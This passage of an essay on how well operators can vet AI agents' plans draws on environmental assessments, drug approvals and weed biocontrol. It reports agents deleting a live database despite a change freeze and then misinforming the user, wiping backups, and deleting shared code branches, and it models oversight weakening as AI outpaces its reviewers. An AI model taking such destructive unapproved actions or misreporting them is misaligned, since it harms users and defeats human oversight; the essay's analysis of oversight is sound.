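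Reading each step separately would also miss harms that come from a combination of steps. The 162 steps form 13,041 pairs, and checking each pair for 39 seconds would take 141 hours, about five times as long as doing the task by hand. The operator would instead read a summary and depend on the AI to mention the combination that matters. If the trend continues for another year, the horizon will be about ten times longer, and reading every step once will take nearly 18 hours.

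These figures are rough. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that plausible errors in the human times could move horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, though the doubling time barely changed. METR's tasks are self-contained and well specified, and its hours reflect how long the work takes someone new to the project, so an experienced employee would often be faster. Work inside companies seems messier. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that at an 80% success rate, horizons estimated from benchmarks are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Many operators may therefore still be reading plans of a manageable length.

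### Three cases of damage

Published incidents can show which step of the checking process failed, but they can't establish a failure rate, because people report cases where an agent destroyed something far more often than cases where someone refused a plan.

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with an agent from the company Replit. He had declared a freeze on changes and told the agent to do nothing more without permission. It deleted his live database anyway, including records on more than 1,000 executives, and then wrongly told him that he could not restore the data. Lemkin never saw a plan that mentioned the deletion, so he had no chance to judge it. The agent either did not predict the loss or did not report it. Replit's chief executive promised to separate test databases from live ones and to add a mode in which the agent could only plan.

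Schneier and Raghavan describe an agent that deleted a company's database and backups in April 2026 in response to a problem it met partway through a job. A planning mode might not have prevented this, because a plan written beforehand would probably not have included the deletion, and even a careful operator could reasonably have approved the plan. Approval would have helped only if the agent had to stop and ask again whenever it departed from the plan.

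In the third case, from Anthropic's internal log of incidents, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning unused copies of a project's code. The agent deleted branches on the shared server that matched a pattern, though the user may have meant only the ones on their own computer. Anthropic does not say whether anyone saw a plan or a request first. If nobody did, the failure was again in reporting. If the user approved the command without noticing that it applied to the shared server, the failure was in understanding.

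### The strike on a school in Minab

The most serious case where people may have relied too much on an AI system is also the least clear. Newsweek reported in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) that Palantir's Maven system helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours early in the US-Israeli war on Iran, which began in February 2026. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing US officials blame old intelligence, ignored warnings, and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, and the Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

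Maven reportedly used Anthropic's Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision, and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike. The public record does not show what the person who approved this target saw, or how long they had to consider it. A thousand targets in a day averages one every 86 seconds, but many people can review targets at once, so the average doesn't show how long this person had.

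If the intelligence was out of date, the person deciding may have seen nothing to suggest that the building was a school, and reading more carefully would not have helped. If someone had raised a warning, the failure came later, when the warning did not reach that person or they did not act on it.

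## The record of human review of projects and policies

The known incidents with AI agents show how approval can fail, but not how often. Older kinds of review provide better numbers on that. For decades, governments have required engineers, drug companies and biologists to predict the effects of their plans, and researchers have since compared some of those predictions with what happened.

### Why people miss consequences

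In 1936 the American sociologist Robert Merton asked why deliberate actions so often have results that nobody foresaw. He stressed that these results need not be bad, and he described five causes. One is ignorance, because people often know too little to predict what an action will do, and finding out takes time they need for other things. Another is error, especially the assumption that what worked before will work again. This fits the experiments in which the options that came to mind were ones that had succeeded in the past.

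People may also want the immediate result so much that they don't consider other consequences, which Merton called the "imperious immediacy of interest". Or they may act on a basic value and treat the consequences as irrelevant. Merton cited Max Weber's example of Protestants who felt a duty to work hard and live plainly. They grew rich, and their wealth then weakened the habit of living plainly. Lastly, a public prediction can change what people do. Marx predicted that wealth would collect in fewer and fewer hands, and Merton thought the prediction had slowed this by encouraging workers to organise.

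Review helps with some of these causes more than others. A reviewer who doesn't share the planner's habits or eagerness to start has a fair chance of noticing what the planner overlooked. Review helps much less when neither of them knows a relevant fact, and less still when the cause is a value they share. A prediction can also go wrong because people read it. If a city announces that nobody can drive on Monday because of wet paint, so many people may go shopping on Sunday that they block the roads.

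Merton also noticed that people claim afterwards to have intended what happened, as when a rider who falls off a horse says he was simply dismounting. Observers who know how something turned out tend to think they could have predicted it, which is called hindsight bias. The best evidence therefore comes from predictions written down in advance.

### Environmental impact statements

A 1969 US law requires federal agencies to describe the expected environmental effects of a major project before they go ahead with it, and many other countries have similar rules. In 1987 Paul Culhane compared 239 forecasts from 29 US environmental impact statements with the actual results. Only 30% of the forecasts were clearly close. Almost as many counted as accurate mainly because they were vague, and relatively few were plainly wrong. Culhane found even fewer impacts that the statements had not anticipated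 at all.

Vagueness makes that last finding less encouraging for approval than it sounds. A statement that predicts "some disruption to traffic" has arguably anticipated almost anything that could happen on a road, including an ambulance that doesn't arrive, but the person approving the project would not have learned about the ambulance from it.

In 1991, an Australian audit by R. C. Buckley reviewed 181 impact statements and found the predictions less than 50% accurate, according to Canadian Consulting Engineer's *Who's assessing the assessments*. That figure measures how close the predicted amounts were to the actual ones, so it can't be compared directly with Culhane's 30%. The article also quotes the ecologist Joanne Treweek, who thought the lack of monitoring made ecological assessment effectively useless for regulation.

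Wood, Dipper and Jones (2000), in *Auditing the Assessment of the Environmental Impacts of Planning Projects*, used site visits, interviews and documents to check 865 predictions that developers had made about 28 British projects. They could test only 488 (56%), because the rest were too vague, concerned a time still in the future, or lacked data. They judged 383 predictions accurate or nearly accurate, which is 79% of those tested but only 44% of the total.

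They found only six impacts that nobody had predicted, compared with 865 predictions. An operator approves whole plans rather than single predictions, so the more relevant rate is six among 28 projects, or about one for every five. Some projects may have had more than one, so at most 21% of projects had an unpredicted impact. The study's abstract doesn't give the size of these six impacts, and a minor one, such as the loss of a few trees, would not have been a reason to reject a motorway.

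Practitioners describe much the same pattern. EIANZ's *Dealing with uncertainty in impact assessment*, from the professional body for environmental practitioners in Australia and New Zealand, says that assessments rarely miss an impact altogether but commonly get its size wrong. It also says that reports tend to leave out how uncertain their predictions are, partly because the writers want to appear confident and avoid challenge. Getting the size wrong can be as bad as missing the impact. An operator who reads that ambulances will take "slightly longer" may approve a plan they would have refused had they known the real delay.

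Predicted benefits can be wrong too. *Most Public Works Forecasts Off By 100%* (Steins, 2005) summarises a study of 183 road and 27 rail projects in 14 countries. The rail forecasts were too high by 106% on average, so fewer than half of the expected passengers turned up. Forecasts had not improved in 30 years. Nine in ten rail forecasts were too high, whereas honest, random errors would have been too low about half the time. This is probably partly because a railway with a high forecast is more likely to win approval. The same kind of selection can favour an AI's most attractive plans. *Years late and millions short* (Collard, Dempsey and colleagues, 2023) points out that decision-makers often accept environmental harm in exchange for economic benefits that hardly anyone checks afterwards.

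These audits can only cover projects that were built, so a terrible dam that a reviewer refused, or that a developer dropped after seeing the draft assessment, would never appear in the figures. The audits therefore show how good the predictions were, but give little evidence of how many bad projects the process stopped. Even the predictions remain poorly studied. *Comparing Actual Environmental Impacts of Projects with Predicted NEPA Environmental Impacts*, a research proposal from AASHTO, the association of American state highway officials, says there is limited or no information about how accurate they turn out to be.

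### New medicines

Drug regulators demand much stronger evidence than planners do, usually including controlled trials in people. Nicholas Downing and colleagues, in *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (2017), followed all 222 new medicines that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved from 2001 to 2010. After approval, 32% were withdrawn, received a new boxed warning (the most serious kind on a label) or were the subject of a public safety notice.

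A third of the drugs had safety events after FDA approval, but that does not mean the FDA was wrong to approve all of them. Medical Xpress' *Safety events common for pharmaceuticals and biologics after FDA approval* (2017) breaks the 123 events down into 61 boxed warnings, 59 safety notices and 3 withdrawals. A drug that gets a new warning usually stays on sale because its benefits still seem worth the risk. An approval is false only if the drug has a consequence that would have led the operator to refuse it. Withdrawals come closest to that, and the three amount to about 1.4% of the 222 drugs.

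Many of the new warnings also concerned risks that somebody already suspected. *Risk for Postmarket Black Box Warnings in FDA-Approved Monoclonal Antibodies* counted 19 boxed warnings added after approval in one large class of drugs, and only 5 of them had no earlier, milder warning on the label. Some of the milder warnings may also have been added after approval, so the reviewers did not necessarily foresee the risks behind the other 14. Still, unsuspected harms seem to have been the minority.

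The trials could hardly have revealed everything. Most of the main trials behind an approval enrol fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less, as The Hospitalist reported. Suppose a drug causes liver failure in 1 patient in 5,000. The chance that a trial with 1,000 patients includes even one case is

1 − (4,999/5,000)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.18

Once a million people take the drug, about 200 will have liver failure. If the harm takes a year to appear, a six-month trial won't show it, however many patients it has. Among the drugs with a safety event, the first event came a median of 4.2 years after approval. This is a clear case of what Merton called ignorance, because even with careful reviewers and an honest company, the relevant fact would not exist yet at the time of review.

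The conditions of the review seem to matter somewhat. Downing and colleagues found more safety events among drugs that the FDA approved close to its legal deadline, which may be a sign of haste. But drugs that it reviewed in less than 200 days had fewer than half as many events as the rest, perhaps because those cases were easy.

Drugs approved on less evidence have more safety problems later. The FDA grants "accelerated approval" to some treatments for serious diseases based on an early sign of benefit, such as a shrinking tumour. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* reports that 36 of 52 cancer drugs approved this way between 2011 and 2020 later had a safety action. The first action came a median of 2.2 years after approval, and two of the drugs left the market for safety reasons. Early approval doesn't explain the whole difference, because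 cancer drugs are often toxic anyway, and a dying patient may reasonably accept the risk.

### Cane toads and thistle weevils

Releasing a new species is closer to the kind of plan that worries AI safety researchers, because it can't be undone. In 1935 government scientists in Queensland imported about 100 cane toads from Hawaii, bred them and released the offspring to control beetles whose grubs ate the roots of growers' sugar cane. Reports of success in Puerto Rico had encouraged them. The toads did little to control the beetles, but they spread across northern Australia and poisoned native predators, such as quolls and large lizards, that tried to eat them.

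Walter Froggatt, a retired government entomologist, warned that the cane toad could become as great a pest as the rabbit, though the toad is a standard example of an unforeseen disaster. The federal government briefly banned further releases, then lifted the ban under pressure from Queensland. The review failed partly because people who badly wanted to kill the beetles the toad was meant to eat overruled Froggatt's objection without testing whether he was right.

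Biologists who release insects to control weeds have a far better record. Before a release, they now keep the insect in quarantine and offer it a range of plants, to see which it will feed and breed on. Suckling and Sforza (2014), in *What Magnitude Are Observed Non-Target Impacts from Weed Biocontrol?*, gathered the reports of harm from all 512 species, nearly all of them insects, that people had released against weeds up to 2012:

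| Worst recorded effect on other plants | Species released | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 469 | 91.6% |
| Occasional feeding | 33 | 6.4% |
| Damage, but no fall in the plant's numbers | 6 | 1.2% |
| Fall in the plant's numbers | 4 | 0.8% |

The true rate of harm is probably a little higher because many releases had no follow-up study, though Suckling and Sforza doubt that anybody would have overlooked a collapsing plant population. The rate also includes insects that died out after release and so couldn't do much damage. If about 61% established themselves, a figure Suckling and Sforza cite from earlier work, the four harmful species make up 1.3% of those that did.

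The comparison with the toad isn't an experiment on review, because most plant-eating insects feed on only one or two families of plants, whereas a toad eats nearly anything that fits in its mouth. But the biologists chose specialised insects because they had a particular harm in mind and could test for it. They also knew to test the weed's relatives first, which covers most of the danger, since the damaged plant belonged to the same family as the weed in 77% of the recorded cases.

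In 1969 biologists released a weevil in North America to eat the seeds of imported thistles, after tests showed it was safe for crops. It was, but it also ate the seeds of native thistles. At least one native thistle species declined, along with some native flies that depended on thistle seeds. Suckling and Sforza call the result predictable, and say that officials in the 1960s valued crops far above native thistles. The officials might well have approved the release even with a perfect forecast. The weevil had spread widely by the time people cared about the native thistles.

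Feeding tests also don't cover the indirect effects of a release. Flies released to control knapweed, another imported weed, became extra food for deer mice, and the mice multiplied. Other weeds sometimes replaced St John's wort where a beetle had removed it. Suckling and Sforza note that, in at least a few cases, nobody had predicted the ecological changes that followed a release.

Strict testing also leads cautious reviewers to reject some harmless insects, because insects usually accept more kinds of plant in a cage than in the wild. Some very successful insects might have failed a modern test, in which case the weeds they control would still be spreading.

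### Acting in stages

Weed control has worked well because reviewers named a kind of harm and tested for it before the release. An operator could similarly keep a list of things that no AI plan may damage and demand evidence about each. This would be quite effective for anything on the list, but it could miss harm to anything left off, as the native thistles were.

The better protection against harms that nobody has listed is to act gradually and keep the ability to stop. Companies usually test a drug on a few dozen people before they test it on hundreds, and the regulator can add warnings or withdraw the drug later. *Analysis of Postapproval Clinical Trials of Therapeutics* describes how the FDA has increasingly moved towards evaluating medicines throughout their use. Its introduction also notes that faster approval pathways often rely on fewer and shorter trials, which makes the later studies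 more important. The ability to stop helped in the three withdrawals in Downing's study, because people could still stop taking the drug after review had missed the problem.

Environmental practitioners call a similar approach adaptive management. A mine might start with a small pit while somebody measures the river, and expand only if the water stays clean. EIANZ warns that this requires a strong management framework, well-targeted monitoring and an effective response. Part of the original difficulty remains, because somebody has to decide what to measure. But this is still easier than prediction, because people can notice harms such as dead fish even if they hadn't planned to monitor them.

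Carrying out a plan in stages can also prevent a harm that no one has thought of. If an AI paints a tenth of a city's cars each day, the other nine tenths can still move, and ambulances can probably get through. A simulated trial would help here only if its designers had included ambulances.

The stages have to be long enough for trouble to appear. With ten stages a week apart, the whole job takes about two months, and a harm that took as long to appear as the typical drug problem would be discovered four years after the last car was finished. Some actions cannot be tried on a small scale. A few weevils are enough to start a population, and the ability to spread by themselves that makes such insects useful also makes them impossible to recall.

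### Imagining that the plan has failed

Reviewers can also try to think harder about what might go wrong. In a *premortem*, a technique that the psychologist Gary Klein popularised in 2007, a team about to start a project imagines that the project has already failed badly. Each member spends a few minutes writing down reasons for the failure, and then they take turns reading them out. This gives people permission to voice doubts they might otherwise keep to themselves, and it should at least briefly weaken the immediate interest that Merton described.

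The usual evidence for the technique is a set of experiments that Deborah Mitchell, Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington published in 1989. They asked people to explain past or future events that were either certain or merely possible. People gave longer explanations, with more concrete details, for events they were told to treat as certain. Whether the event was in the past or the future seemed to matter much less.

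These experiments measured how many reasons people gave for an event. The events were imaginary, so nobody could find out which reasons were right. Management writers often cite the work as showing that imagining an outcome has already happened makes people 30% better at correctly identifying the reasons for future outcomes, but the experiments don't support the word "correctly".

More reasons should help a little. Suppose each reason an operator writes down has an independent 2% chance of describing the harm the plan would actually cause. Ten reasons would have an 18% chance of including it, and thirteen would have a 23% chance. That improvement is worth a few minutes' work, but a list of thirteen would still miss the harm more than three times out of four. The extra reasons may also be less useful than the first ten, because people tend to start with the likeliest.

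In 2010 Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins tested the premortem by having 178 students assess a university's plan for a flu epidemic. Each student used one of several methods, including a premortem, a list of pros and cons, and a general critique. The premortem lowered confidence in the plan more than any other method. This is useful if people are normally too confident, as planners often are. But no epidemic followed to test the plan, so the experiment can't show whether the students' doubts were justified. A method that made operators equally suspicious of good and bad plans would lead them to refuse more plans without helping them tell the two apart.

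Research on forecasting gives mixed evidence that people judge better after considering how they might be wrong. In 1980 Asher Koriat, Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff found that people who wrote down a reason why their answer to a quiz question might be wrong became less overconfident. But when Ian Newby-Clark and colleagues asked people in 2000 to describe pessimistic scenarios for their own projects, the scenarios had little effect on when they expected to finish, so people can evidently think of a way to fail and then ignore it. Asking for a very long list of ways to fail may even backfire, because someone who struggles to think of a tenth may conclude that failure is unlikely.

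A premortem is therefore probably more useful for raising questions than for reaching a verdict. An operator who writes "an emergency happens while the paint is wet" has anticipated that consequence and can ask the AI about emergencies. The operator then has something definite to test, as the biologists did.

### Where an AI planner differs

Human reviewers already depend on reports from people who want approval. British developers supply the environmental statements for their own projects, and drug companies run most of the trials of their own drugs. An operator should expect the vague predictions that Culhane found, and the missing uncertainties that EIANZ describes, in an AI's reports as well.

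In other ways the human record probably overstates how well operators would vet an AI's plan. Regulators employ specialists who spend months on one drug, while the people in the approval experiments took well under a minute for each request. Biologists have released insects against weeds for about 150 years and can learn from earlier cases, but an operator may have to judge a plan unlike any that came before. Human planners also rarely think of the most horrible plans, so the error rates of human review apply to a set of plans that contains few of them, whereas an AI may propose more.

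The largest difference is what the planner knows. A highway engineer and the official who reviews the highway have roughly equal abilities. When both miss something, it is often because nobody knew it, as with a side effect that could be found only after a million patients had taken the drug. An AI that predicts better than people might have foreseen the deer mice, or worked out the liver failures from the drug's chemistry. It would then avoid some failures that careful human review can't prevent.

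But a planner that knows more than its reviewer is also harder to check. In the invented example of the checking chain, the operator stopped 55% of bad plans. Suppose a more capable AI raises the chance of predicting the harm from 0.9 to 0.99, but its explanations are so difficult that the operator's chance of understanding them falls from 0.8 to 0.6. The operator now stops

0.99 × 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.95 = 0.45

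or 45% of bad plans, which is worse than before, although the AI almost never fails to see the harm coming.
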